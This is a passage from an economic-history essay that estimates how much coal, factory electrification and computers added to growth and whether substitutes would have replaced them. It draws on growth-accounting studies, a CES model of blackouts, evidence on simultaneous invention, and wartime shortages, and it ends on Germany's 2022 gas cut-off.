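Fernihough and O'Rourke studied the growth of European cities. Before the Industrial Revolution, cities near coalfields grew no faster than others, but from 1800 they grew faster. Coal accounts for about 60 per cent of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900. To rule out the possibility that people had looked harder for coal near big cities, they also used distance from rocks of the Carboniferous period, in which coal formed long before cities existed. The result holds when they leave out the United Kingdom.

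This is strong evidence that coal determined where industry grew, but weaker evidence about how much richer coal made Europe, because coal towns, like American counties with good railways, drew some of their people from elsewhere. Without coal, some of those people would have lived in ports or in valleys with good rivers, and we can't tell from city sizes how much less they would have earned there.

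Sceptics also point out that fuel was a small part of costs in most industries. The economic historian Joel Mokyr put it at no more than 4 per cent in Irish industries other than metalworking. But fuel's share of costs can be small because fuel is cheap. Between 1875 and 1884 British cotton mills burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, which they could afford only because coal was so cheap.

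## Did growth need electricity, and does its small share of costs settle the matter?

Electric power, like coal, accounted for only a small part of most factories' spending. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, puts fuel or purchased electricity at 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a unit of output in early twentieth-century America. Yet the car maker Henry Ford said that "modern industry could not be carried on with the belt and line shaft", the system that electric motors replaced. If Ford was right, the amount factories spent on electricity was a very poor measure of its value to them.

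### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts connected the shaft to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath it even if the work called for a different order. All the shafts turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use, and took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

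Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machines in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. In a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories moved to "group drive", giving each department its own motor and a short shaft, so that managers could shut down one department while the others worked. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. Since fuel was at most 3 per cent of costs, the saving was less than 1 per cent of the cost of the product.

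The larger change was "unit drive", which put a motor on every machine. It needed five to seven times the motor capacity of a single motor driving the same group of machines, but the machines could now be arranged in the order of the work, and cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories often got 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

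Crocker was an enthusiast, and his reports came from firms that had chosen to electrify, so a typical factory probably gained less. Even so, his reports show how electricity could matter far more than its cost suggests, because most of the gain came from using buildings, machines and workers better.

### Why the gain came forty years late

In 1990 Paul David pointed out that electricity raised factory productivity substantially only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. Devine's figures for American manufacturing show the same delay. The productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 set at 100.

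| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | none | 100 | 100 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1919, while electric motors were replacing steam engines. It then grew by 5.6 per cent a year in the 1920s, although capital per hour worked rose by only 13 per cent over the decade. For forty years factories had needed more and more capital per unit of output, but that trend reversed in the 1920s. This is what we would expect if owners had by then learned to arrange their factories around electric power.

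Several things slowed the spread of unit drive. Few owners would scrap a working steam plant, so it spread mainly through new factories. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and had to redesign them. Most factories also had to generate their own electricity until the steam turbine helped power companies sell it cheaply. The share of factories' motor capacity that ran on purchased power rose from 36 per cent in 1909 to 57 per cent in 1919.

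David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, generalises from such cases. A general purpose technology brings its benefits only once people have also developed new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and regulations, which usually takes decades. Until then, he warns, money and effort spent on failed experiments can hold productivity down.

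A simpler explanation for at least part of the delay is that most factories could not yet get cheap electricity. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) tested this with data on 142 industries in the largest American urban areas from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines were short, so factories near a hydroelectric station could get cheap power long before others. Cheap power should matter more to industries that use a lot of energy. The study therefore compared how the productivity gap between high-energy and low-energy industries changed in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant and in counties further away.

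Near the plants, energy-intensive industries were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920, productivity in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use had grown about 10 per cent more near the plants than elsewhere, relative to an industry at the 25th percentile. Factories near the plants also changed their equipment and mix of jobs within about ten years. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries across the whole country, regardless of location, they found the long delay again. So factories seem to have adapted fairly quickly once they had cheap power, and the national delay seems to have come from the time it took to build power lines.

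### How much electricity added

The most direct evidence comes from comparing individual factories. In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent. Electrified mills had 12 per cent higher total factor productivity (TFP) than the others, but better-run mills may have been quicker to electrify. Damron therefore compared each mill before and after it electrified, and estimated that electricity raised output per worker by 10 per cent and TFP by 9 per cent.

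The mills that used only electricity did much better than those that combined it with steam or water, which fits the idea that the gain came from rearranging the factory. It didn't come from running more night shifts or making better cloth.

Manufacturing produced about a quarter of American output, so a 9 per cent gain in every factory would have raised national output by a little over 2 per cent, or about one year's growth. This estimate is rough because it extends a result from one industry in one state to the whole country. The 9 per cent figure is still useful evidence on the next best alternative, because it comes from a comparison with real mills that ran on steam or water in the same years. In 1920 such mills were still in business, at about nine-tenths of the productivity they would have had with electricity.

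In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) started from the national total instead. They split American TFP growth between 1899 and 1941 among 38 industries, after allowing for better-educated workers. To look for spillovers from electricity, they tested whether productivity growth sped up more in the manufacturing industries that added the most electric motors per hour worked. It did in the 1920s, but they found no reliable link in the 1930s.

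They credited electricity with 0.23 of the 1.63 percentage points of annual TFP growth in the 1920s, or about 14 per cent. Spillovers in manufacturing accounted for 0.16 points, and the industries that generated power and made electrical equipment accounted for the rest. Over ten years, electricity's contribution adds up to 2.3 per cent of output, close to the rough figure from the cotton mills. The spillover estimate is only a correlation, though, and industries that were already improving fast may have bought more motors.

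The same study tested a broader claim by the economist Robert Gordon, who credits the rapid growth of the mid-twentieth century to a few "great inventions": electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communications and entertainment. Together with their offshoots, including modern shops, these accounted for just under 40 per cent of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. The three industries that contributed most were shops and warehouses, railways, and farms. Some of their progress depended on the great inventions, but much of it had other sources.

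Crafts had earlier made a higher estimate, that electricity added 0.54 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour between 1899 and 1929, out of a total of 2.15. Of this, 0.24 came from investment in electrical equipment, 0.24 from spillovers and 0.06 from productivity gains in the electrical industries. As with railways, the money spent on equipment would have earned something elsewhere, so the remaining 0.30 is the better guide to whether growth needed electricity. Over thirty years it comes to about 9 per cent of income, or four and a half years of growth at 2 per cent. Including the investment raises this to about eight years.

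If Crafts's spillovers came almost entirely in the 1920s, they would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in that decade, more than four times the figure he and his co-authors later found. Economists have only a rough idea of how large the spillovers were. But even on the higher estimate, output per hour would have grown by 1.6 per cent a year without electricity's contribution. In the twenty years before 1899, when electric motors were rare, output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year.

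Electricity also changed where people worked. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, used natural hydropower potential to separate the effect of new transmission lines from other local differences. They found that electrification explains 28 per cent of the rise in manufacturing's share of employment between 1910 and 1940, and 16 per cent of the fall in agriculture's. If those figures are right, most of the move from farms to factories had other causes.

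### What people would have used instead

Steam was a good substitute for electricity in large factories, where in the early 1890s a steam engine could still drive machines more cheaply than electric motors. Small steam engines wasted much more fuel, so many small firms rented space in a large building and took their power from the landlord's shaft. Gas engines, which burned gas inside the cylinder, suited small workshops better, but they also needed belts and shafts to drive several machines. Factories could use gas for lighting, but it was dirtier than electric light and more likely to start a fire.

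None of these substitutes could divide power cheaply among hundreds of machines or carry it far. In 1893 a mill in Columbia, South Carolina, used electricity to bring power from water wheels across a canal because a mechanical connection was impractical. Without electricity, factories would have had to stay near rivers or bring in coal, and they would have kept using shafts to drive their machines.

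The estimates so far are mostly about factories, where substitutes existed. It is much harder to say what would have replaced electricity in telephones, radio or aluminium smelting. An economy that never had electric motors in its factories might have been a few per cent poorer in 1929, but estimates from cotton mills can't measure the loss of electronics, which could not exist without electricity.

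### A small bill and a large blackout

Today a blackout stops almost everything, although electricity is only a few per cent of costs. Hulten's theorem values a small loss by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If we apply the same rule to a large loss, losing 80 per cent of an input that accounts for 2 per cent of GDP costs only 1.6 per cent of GDP, which seems too low for a long power cut.

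Hornbeck and Rotemberg dropped the theorem's assumption of an efficient economy when they studied railways. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, kept that assumption and worked out the effects of large changes. The effect of a large loss, like that of a large improvement, depends on how the industry's share of spending changes. If buyers can't easily switch to something else, they pay more and more for what is left, and each further unit lost reduces total output by more than the one before.

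Oil is the best-known example. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) notes that sharp rises in the oil price came before almost all American recessions, and seem to matter far more than the size of the oil industry would suggest. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for these effects almost triples the estimated damage to world output from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

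### Losing four-fifths of the supply

A simple model shows how much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity near zero means hardly at all. Suppose that electricity accounts for 2 per cent of costs and everything else for 98 per cent. Call the elasticity σ, and measure output *Y*, electricity *E* and all other inputs *X* so that each starts at 1. The standard formula with a constant elasticity is

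*Y* = (0.98 × *X*^r + 0.02 × *E*^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Now cut the electricity supply by 80 per cent, so that *E* is 0.2, and keep everything else at 1. If σ is 0.2, then r is −4. Raising 0.2 to the power −4 gives 625, so

*Y* = (0.98 + 0.02 × 625)^(−1/4) = 13.48^(−1/4) ≈ 0.52

Output falls by about 48 per cent. If σ is 0.7, it falls by about 4.5 per cent. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *X*^0.98 × *E*^0.02, and output falls by about 3 per cent. That is about twice the 1.6 per cent from simple scaling, because each further cut removes a larger proportion of the remaining electricity.

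| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if supply falls 10% | If it falls 50% | If it falls 80% | Electricity's share of costs after the 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 4.5% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 6.3% | 48% | 93% |

After a 10 per cent cut, the three results are almost the same, and Hulten's theorem is a good approximation whatever the elasticity. After an 80 per cent cut, the results differ greatly. With an elasticity of 0.2, the last unit of electricity becomes worth about 120 times its old price, because workers and machines can do so little without it. The original 2 per cent share doesn't predict this because it measures what a little more or less electricity is worth when there is plenty.

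The model assumes that the remaining power goes wherever it is worth most. A real blackout hits hospitals and warehouses alike, so the loss can be larger unless the authorities ration power sensibly. The elasticities are illustrations, and the right ones are hard to find because most of the evidence comes from small changes in price and supply. Economists faced the same difficulty in 2022 when they estimated the cost of a German gas cut-off.

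### A week and a generation

Replacing electricity is difficult in a week and much easier over decades. Before a firm builds a factory, it can choose whether its machines run on steam, gas or electricity and how much power they use. Once it has bought electric machines, it can only run them or leave them idle. If it lost its power supply for good, it might find a generator within a week. Within a few years it could replace some of its machines, and within thirty it could replace nearly all of them and move to a place with better alternatives. Other firms would meanwhile have a strong reason to invent better substitutes.

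So an elasticity of 0.2 might be reasonable for a week, and 0.7 or 1 for a longer period. Losing 80 per cent of the electricity supply would then be a disaster at first but later reduce income by only 3 to 5 per cent. A technology can be vital in the short run and largely replaceable in the long run. A blackout therefore can't show that growth needed electricity, just as stopping every train in 1890 couldn't have shown that growth needed railways.

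Losing 48 per cent of output for one week reduces the year's output by only about 0.9 per cent. A permanent loss of 3 per cent reduces output by more than three times as much every year, though people would notice it less than a blackout.

Some products remain hard to replace even after decades. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that the United States lost 20 percentage points of TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 because industries with slow productivity growth took up a rising share of spending. People kept buying these industries' products even as they became relatively more expensive, so faster progress elsewhere could not fully make up for the slow growth.

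The model also breaks down when used to estimate output without any electricity. With an elasticity of 1 or less, it predicts zero output, which is clearly wrong, since American factories more than doubled their output between 1879 and 1899 with hardly any electric motors. With an elasticity of 1.1, the loss is 20 per cent, and with an elasticity of 2 it is only 4 per cent. We can't tell from small changes in electricity supply which elasticity is closest, because they have almost the same effect on output at all of them.

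## How much growth would have been lost without computers?

In 1987, when American businesses had been buying computers for more than thirty years, the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour had grown by about 2.5 per cent a year between 1953 and 1968, but by only 0.7 per cent a year between 1973 and 1979, while computers were spreading.

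Studies of individual firms, reviewed in Brynjolfsson's *The Productivity of Information Technology* (1991), were no more encouraging. Gary Loveman had examined 60 manufacturing businesses and found that information technology (IT) added roughly nothing to their output. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt had estimated that manufacturers got back only about 80 cents from the last dollar they spent on it. Brynjolfsson did not think this proved that computers were useless, because service industries used over 80 per cent of IT and statisticians had no good way of measuring what a bank or an insurer produces. Customers value being able to withdraw money from a cash machine at midnight, but this adds almost nothing to the bank's measured output.

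Brynjolfsson also showed that the effect was bound to be hard to see. The country's stock of IT was worth about 10 per cent of a year's output. If it earned a generous 20 per cent a year, it added 2 per cent to output, or less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year over thirty years. This calculation values computers at their prices at the time, so it misses most of the gain from the fall in those prices. Later estimates were several times higher.

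### Computing beside steam and electricity

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, argued that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much from IT so soon. He applied the same growth accounting to steam, electricity and IT, which he defined as computers, software and communications equipment.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth (points a year) | Share of growth in GDP per person |
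|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 4% |
| | 1800–30 | 0.01 | 2% |
| | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| IT, United States | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

In the years when Solow could not see computers in the productivity statistics, they were already contributing more to growth than steam ever had and about as much as electricity had in its first decades. Only electricity's spillovers in the 1920s had no clear counterpart in computing.

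The comparison favours computers a little, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. They estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory, so they count a faster machine at the same price as a price cut. Nobody has prices like these for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimated that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to IT's contribution to growth. Without it, IT's contribution before 1995 is still much larger than steam's, but roughly equal to electricity's.

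### What the accounts leave open

The IT figures come from Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve. Crafts later tabulated an update of their work, which covers American businesses outside farming. The table gives percentage points of annual growth in output per hour.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in IT | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Productivity gains in making IT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
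| **All IT** | **0.68** | **0.87** | **1.79** |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| **Growth in output per hour** | **1.36** | **1.54** | **2.43** |

The contribution of everything else hardly changed, so in these accounts IT explains all of the speed-up in the late 1990s. This does not necessarily mean that output per hour would have grown by about 0.65 per cent a year without computers.

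Crafts warns that the figures don't show how much faster growth was because of IT, which is a "much harder" question. Without computers, some of the money spent on them would have gone into other investments, as with railways. But firms might also have invested less in things that computers made more profitable, such as warehouses that can track every item in them.

The table still gives a rough range. Over the 28 years, output per hour grew by about 1.6 per cent a year. If IT had never become cheaper to make, and the money spent on it had earned a normal return elsewhere, only the growth in the second row would have been lost. Growth would have fallen to about 1.2 per cent a year, leaving output per hour about 11 per cent lower by 2001, a delay of five to six years at 2 per cent growth. If the money had earned nothing elsewhere, growth would have fallen to about 0.7 per cent a year, and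 output per hour would have been about 23 per cent lower by 2001. That would have been a serious loss, but output per hour would still have risen by about a fifth over the period.

Growth in American output per hour sped up in the late 1990s but slowed again after about 2004, to roughly 1.5 per cent a year over the next fifteen years, even as smartphones and fast internet connections spread. Computers therefore seem more likely to have raised the level of income than to have permanently raised its growth rate.

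### What cheaper computers were worth to buyers

Bayoumi and Haacker (2002), in *It's Not What You Make, It's How You Use IT*, asked how much the people and firms that bought IT gained from the fall in its price. Between 1985 and 2001, the quality-adjusted price of computers in the United States fell by 95.7 per cent relative to other prices. The price of software fell by 41 per cent and that of communications equipment by 46 per cent.

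Correcting for demand matters a great deal when prices fall this much. A computer that cost $1 in 2001 would have cost about $23 at 1985 prices, so the simple social saving is $22 for every dollar spent, which is implausibly large. Bayoumi and Haacker used spending in 41 countries between 1992 and 1999 to estimate how demand responds to price. They estimated a price elasticity of 1.31 for computers, 1.05 for software and 0.87 for communications equipment. At an elasticity of 1.31, the gain from computers falls to about $2 for every dollar spent.

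On this basis, the United States gained 5.6 per cent of GDP between 1985 and 2001, or just under three years of growth at 2 per cent. This is a consumer surplus that includes firms' purchases, because the estimate allows for demand, though Bayoumi and Haacker call it a social saving. For 1992–99 the gain was 4.1 per cent of GDP, of which computers accounted for 2.8 points.

The elasticity for computers is the least certain part of the calculation. American data alone suggested 1.79 instead of 1.31. Bayoumi and Haacker report that a value of 1.8 would raise the gain from computers by 63 per cent. The demand correction gives the opposite result when we hold spending at its actual level, so they seem to have let predicted spending rise as well in their test.

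Crafts compared the two methods. The gain to American buyers in 1992–99 came to 0.59 percentage points of growth a year. Bart van Ark and colleagues used growth accounting to estimate that IT contributed 0.71 points a year to American GDP growth in 1990–95 and 1.29 in 1995–2000, about two-thirds of it from investment. The gain to buyers is smaller mainly because it leaves out the return on that investment.

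The gap between these figures matters for claims like one by Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecoms regulator. The Hudson Institute quotes him as saying in 2014 that the technology boom accounted for about a third of economic growth in the 1990s. That is about right as a measure of contribution, since American GDP grew by roughly 3.4 per cent a year in that decade and van Ark's figures for the technology's contribution average 1.0 percentage points. But the gain to buyers was only about 15 per cent of growth in 1992–99, so most of the growth Hundt credited to the boom would probably have happened anyway.

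Even the 5.6 per cent measures only what the improvement in computers between 1985 and 2001 was worth, not the value of having computers. It compares the prices of those two years, and most large firms already owned computers in 1985. Crafts's figure for steam between 1870 and 1910 also measures the value of a period of improvement.

### Why Australia gained more than Malaysia

By 2000 Malaysia's IT production equalled 31.5 per cent of its GDP, while Australia produced almost no IT. Yet Australia gained more from the fall in IT prices.

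| Country | IT production, 2000 (% of GDP) | Added to GDP growth, 1996–2000 (points a year) | Added to growth in domestic spending (points a year) | Gain to buyers, 1985–2001 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 39.2 | 6.71 | 0.30 | 5.4 |
| Malaysia | 31.5 | 3.31 | 0.21 | 3.4 |
| United States | 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 5.6 |
| Australia | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 5.0 |

Suppose a Malaysian factory exports 1,000 chips at $10 each. Its productivity doubles, competition halves the price, and it now exports 2,000 chips at $5. The factory's output doubles in real GDP, but it still earns $10,000, which buys no more imports than before. The gain goes to whoever buys the chips, such as a bank in Sydney that now pays half as much for its equipment. Much of the British cotton spinners' gain had gone to foreign customers in the same way.

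A country's gain therefore depends mostly on how much IT it buys. Australia spent 4.1 per cent of its GDP on IT in 1999 and Malaysia spent 3.1 per cent. Richer countries tend to spend a larger share because demand for IT rises faster than income. Singapore did well in the last column because it both bought and produced a lot of IT.

These figures assume that competition left producers with no lasting extra profit. Bayoumi and Haacker argue that the industry's many failures offset its star performers, as in other competitive industries. The figures also leave out any gain to Malaysian workers who left worse-paid jobs for the new factories, so the table may understate how much Malaysia benefited from making IT.

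### Mainframes in banks

Banks and insurers were among the first heavy users of computers, and their output is among the hardest to measure. *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance* (Bresnahan 1986) avoids this problem by looking at how much computing financial firms bought as its price fell. If these firms compete with one another, they buy computers on behalf of their customers, so their demand curve for computers shows what the customers would be willing to pay.

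According to *The Search for R&D Spillovers* (Griliches 1998), Bresnahan calculated the gain to financial firms and their customers using only the fall in computer prices, taken from earlier studies, and an assumed elasticity of demand. Bresnahan concluded that the gain was very large and that computer makers had captured none of it.

Bresnahan's result was large because computer prices fell so fast. *Computers And Growth*, by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, estimates that American computer prices fell 19 per cent a year between 1958 and 1992. After fifteen years at that rate, a computer costs about a twenty-fourth of its old price. If the elasticity of demand is 1, buyers gain about $3.20 for every dollar they spend. If it is 0.5 they gain nearly $8, and if it is 1.5 only $1.60. Bresnahan's result therefore depends heavily on an elasticity he assumed. It also depends on competition, which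 regulators then restricted by limiting the interest American banks could pay and where they could open branches.

Griliches adds that case studies like this one tend to pick successes. Finance was an unusually good customer for computers, so we can't assume that other industries gained as much per dollar. *Some Estimates of the Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (Brynjolfsson 1994) covers the whole country. Its four methods all put the net value of American IT spending in 1987, the year of Solow's remark, at about $50 billion to $70 billion. That was between 1 and 1.5 per cent of GDP, and roughly three times what buyers had paid the producers.

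### Gains from reorganising work

All of these estimates leave out spillovers. Firms that buy computers often have to change how they work before the machines make them more productive, much as factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around electric motors. *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* found that between 1968 and 1983 the average mainframe in use was never more than six or seven years behind the best, so slow delivery of hardware doesn't seem to have been the obstacle to these gains.

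In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) estimated that the capital associated with computers, including new skills and ways of working, could be at least five times what the accounts record. They concluded that growth accounting may capture only about half the benefits of computers. Doubling IT's contribution for 1996–2001 gives 3.6 percentage points a year, more than all measured growth in those years. If they are right, the output statistics must also miss many of the uncounted benefits, such as convenience and variety.

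Spillovers that do show up in measured output can't have been nearly as large, unless the rest of the economy was becoming less productive. They would appear as productivity growth outside the IT industry, which was only 0.47 points a year in 1996–2001. In 2001 Crafts thought this growth would provide the evidence for spillovers, because early figures showed it more than doubling after 1995, from 0.51 to 1.13 points. Most of that increase disappeared in the update.

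Advocates of the industry have made larger claims, such as the estimate in ITIF's *Digital Prosperity* (2007) that IT raises worker productivity three to five times as much as other capital. Much of that gap exists because computers go out of date quickly, so they must earn more to cover the cost of replacing them. A computer that loses a quarter of its value every year has to earn 32 per cent a year to leave its owner a 7 per cent return, while a building that loses 3 per cent a year has to earn only 10 per cent.

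Free internet services are also left out because they have no prices from which to draw a demand curve. Economists are still looking for substitutes for those prices. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and two co-authors released a paper that uses the time people in China spend on each app to measure how much they gain from having so many apps.

### What would have done the work instead

People and simpler machines already did much of the work that the first computers took over. The US Census Office used punched-card machines to count the population in 1890, and by the 1940s large firms and government departments were using them for payrolls and bills. Office work was growing rapidly well before computers arrived. Engineers used analogue devices, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as the turning of a wheel, to predict tides and solve equations. Scientists and civil servants mostly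 computerised calculations that they had already broken down into routine steps for clerks or punched-card machines.

For this kind of work, the next best alternative to computers is fairly clear, and the loss from doing without them is limited to the extra cost of clerks and tabulators. As computing became cheaper, people used it for things that no number of clerks could have done. *Computers and productivity in the information economy* describes how office computers at first replaced workers but later became tools that most employees worked with, especially after personal computers spread in the early 1980s.

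Some calculations are worthless if they are finished late. During the First World War, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson spent weeks calculating a six-hour weather forecast by hand. In 1950 one of the first electronic computers took about 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast, and later machines were fast enough to be useful. A CT scanner takes X-rays from many angles and needs a computer to turn them into a picture of the inside of the body. Librarians and printed indexes helped people find documents before computers, but nothing could search millions of them in a second.

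Pricing today's computing at the cost of clerks would repeat the mistake of assuming that, without railroads, every ton of grain would have gone by wagon. A clerk who does one sum every ten seconds does about 720,000 in a working year. An ordinary personal computer of the late 1990s could do 100 million in a second, a year's work for about 140 clerks. No one would have hired those clerks, because most of the sums are worth doing only when they cost almost nothing.

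We could instead extend the demand curve up to a price at which nobody buys a computer. At Bayoumi and Haacker's elasticity of 1.31, the total value of computers to their buyers is 1/(1.31 − 1), or about 3.2 times what they spend. For software, the same method gives 20 times spending. For communications equipment, where the elasticity is below 1, the value is infinite. Because nobody has observed how people behave at such prices, a small change in the elasticity moves the answer from a few per cent of GDP to an absurdly large figure.

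It is also hard to say what a world without computers would have contained. A world without transistors would also have lacked modern radios, telephone exchanges and hearing aids, so the loss would be much larger than the estimates here. If transistors did exist, engineers would have built them into punched-card machines, which already used electronic valves to multiply by the late 1940s. If those faster machines could also follow a changeable list of instructions, they would be computers.

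## If a technology had been missing, would something else have taken its place?

A world without computers, or any other single technology, is hard to describe because its people would still want what the technology did and would look for another way to get it. A historian's estimate of the loss depends heavily on what the historian thinks those people would have come up with. Inventions that several people made at about the same time can help with that judgement, as can cases where a country actually lost something it thought it couldn't do without.

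### Inventions that several people made at once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both worked out calculus, and Daguerre and Talbot each found a way to fix a photograph. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a society has the necessary knowledge and parts, somebody will put them together.

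In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries are normally made independently by more than one person. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 three and 17 four. Merton thought many apparent exceptions were races that ended early, because scientists drop a project when they see somebody else publish the result. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the legal scholar Mark Lemley applied the idea to patents, arguing that almost every significant technology was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, and that the true exceptions often came from an accident or a failed experiment.

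These lists are biased because they can't include inventions that nobody made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 how much this matters by imagining a thousand people each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, and two or more people, usually two, reach for each of the other 264. That is very close to the pattern Merton found. So hundreds of simultaneous discoveries are compatible with hundreds more that only one person made, and as many again that could have been made but that everybody missed.

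Price's tree also suggests how replaceable an inventor is. If the one person who picked a given apple were removed, the chance that somebody else would reach for it in the same round would still be about 63 per cent, rising to 86 per cent by the end of a second round. On this model, most inventions would have come anyway, but some would have come late.

Critics also doubt that the people listed as simultaneous inventors invented the same thing. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. But as *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016) points out, Bell filed a patent application he had been preparing for some time, while Gray filed only a caveat, a notice of an invention still in progress. The Patent Office later invited Gray to apply for a patent, and he declined. *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects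 that Lemley treats such inventors as interchangeable when they were not.

John Howells and Ron Katznelson, writing on the patent website IPWatchdog (2011), complained that Lemley's evidence included the discovery of oxygen and the theory of evolution, which are not inventions. Chemists who study air separately will find the same oxygen, but that doesn't show that engineers who want electric light will build the same lamp. Lemley had said that William Sawyer and Albon Man invented the light bulb before Edison, but according to IPWatchdog, their lamps burned for only a few hours, and the courts held their patent invalid.

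That lamp was a different invention from Edison's under patent law, but an economist would treat it as an early version of the next best alternative and ask how good it would have become if Edison's had never existed.

A fairer test would use two societies that had no contact. The Americas and the rest of the world came close to this for more than ten thousand years before Columbus. People on both sides of the ocean independently invented farming, cities and writing. But nobody in the Americas smelted iron, and although Mexican potters made small clay animals with wheels, nobody built a cart. The Incas ran a large empire without carts, using good roads, porters and llamas. So some inventions were made twice, and where one wasn't, people managed without it, though this probably left them poorer.

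Even a perfect record of simultaneous invention would show only that the world didn't need Bell, though it might still have needed the telephone. But if somebody else would have built a telephone within a few years, the realistic counterfactual is a short delay rather than a world that never has telephones. Suppose a technology worth 5 per cent of national income arrives ten years late and growth otherwise runs as before. The country loses 5 per cent of its income in each of those years, or about half a year's income in total, and then catches up.

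### Food and rubber in wartime

Wars test substitution more directly, because they sometimes cut off a supply that people had called essential. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson studied British food supplies in the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. Britain relied more on foreign food in each war than in the one before, and by 1914 it imported about four-fifths of its wheat. Yet Olson found that Britain had its worst food troubles in the Napoleonic Wars, when it grew nearly all its own grain, and coped best in the Second World War. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if imported food had been indispensable, since each war should then have brought the country closer to starvation.

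Britons needed food, but not from any particular source. Farmers ploughed up pasture, because an acre of wheat or potatoes feeds several times as many people as an acre of grass grazed by cattle. Millers left more of the grain in the flour, and farmers kept fewer pigs and hens, which eat grain that people could eat. Olson argued that a country short of one thing can move land, labour and ships from less urgent uses to supplying it. A richer and better-governed country has more of these resources to move and moves them faster.

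Germany did not manage this in the First World War. The Allied blockade cut it off from imported food and fertiliser while the army took men and horses from the farms. Several hundred thousand civilians died of hunger and related diseases. Olson's British cases are therefore evidence about what a well-run rich country can do when some of its ships still get through.

Rubber is the more dramatic case. Early in 1942 Japan captured Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and the United States lost about 90 per cent of its natural rubber. American factories made roughly 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941 and more than 700,000 tons in 1944, more than all the rubber Americans had used in 1940. The government spent around $700 million on the plants, about a third of 1 per cent of one year's national product. It also rationed petrol and lowered speed limits, mainly to save tyres until the new plants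 were running.

The United States could expand synthetic rubber production this fast during the war because the invention already existed. German chemists had worked out how to make the main type, from butadiene and styrene, around 1930. American firms had made very little of it because natural rubber was cheaper. The episode is therefore evidence of how quickly people could scale up a known substitute when they had to. If chemists had not yet invented one, the same spending might have produced no substitute for years.

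### Germany without Russian gas

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was buying about 55 per cent of its natural gas from Russia and had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied gas. Economists and business leaders publicly disagreed in advance about what would happen if the gas stopped, so the case is an unusually good test of claims that something is essential.

Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, said that a cut-off could bring Germany's "worst crisis since the end of World War II". The director of an industry-funded institute warned of up to three million more unemployed. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations estimated that output would fall by 6 to 12 per cent.

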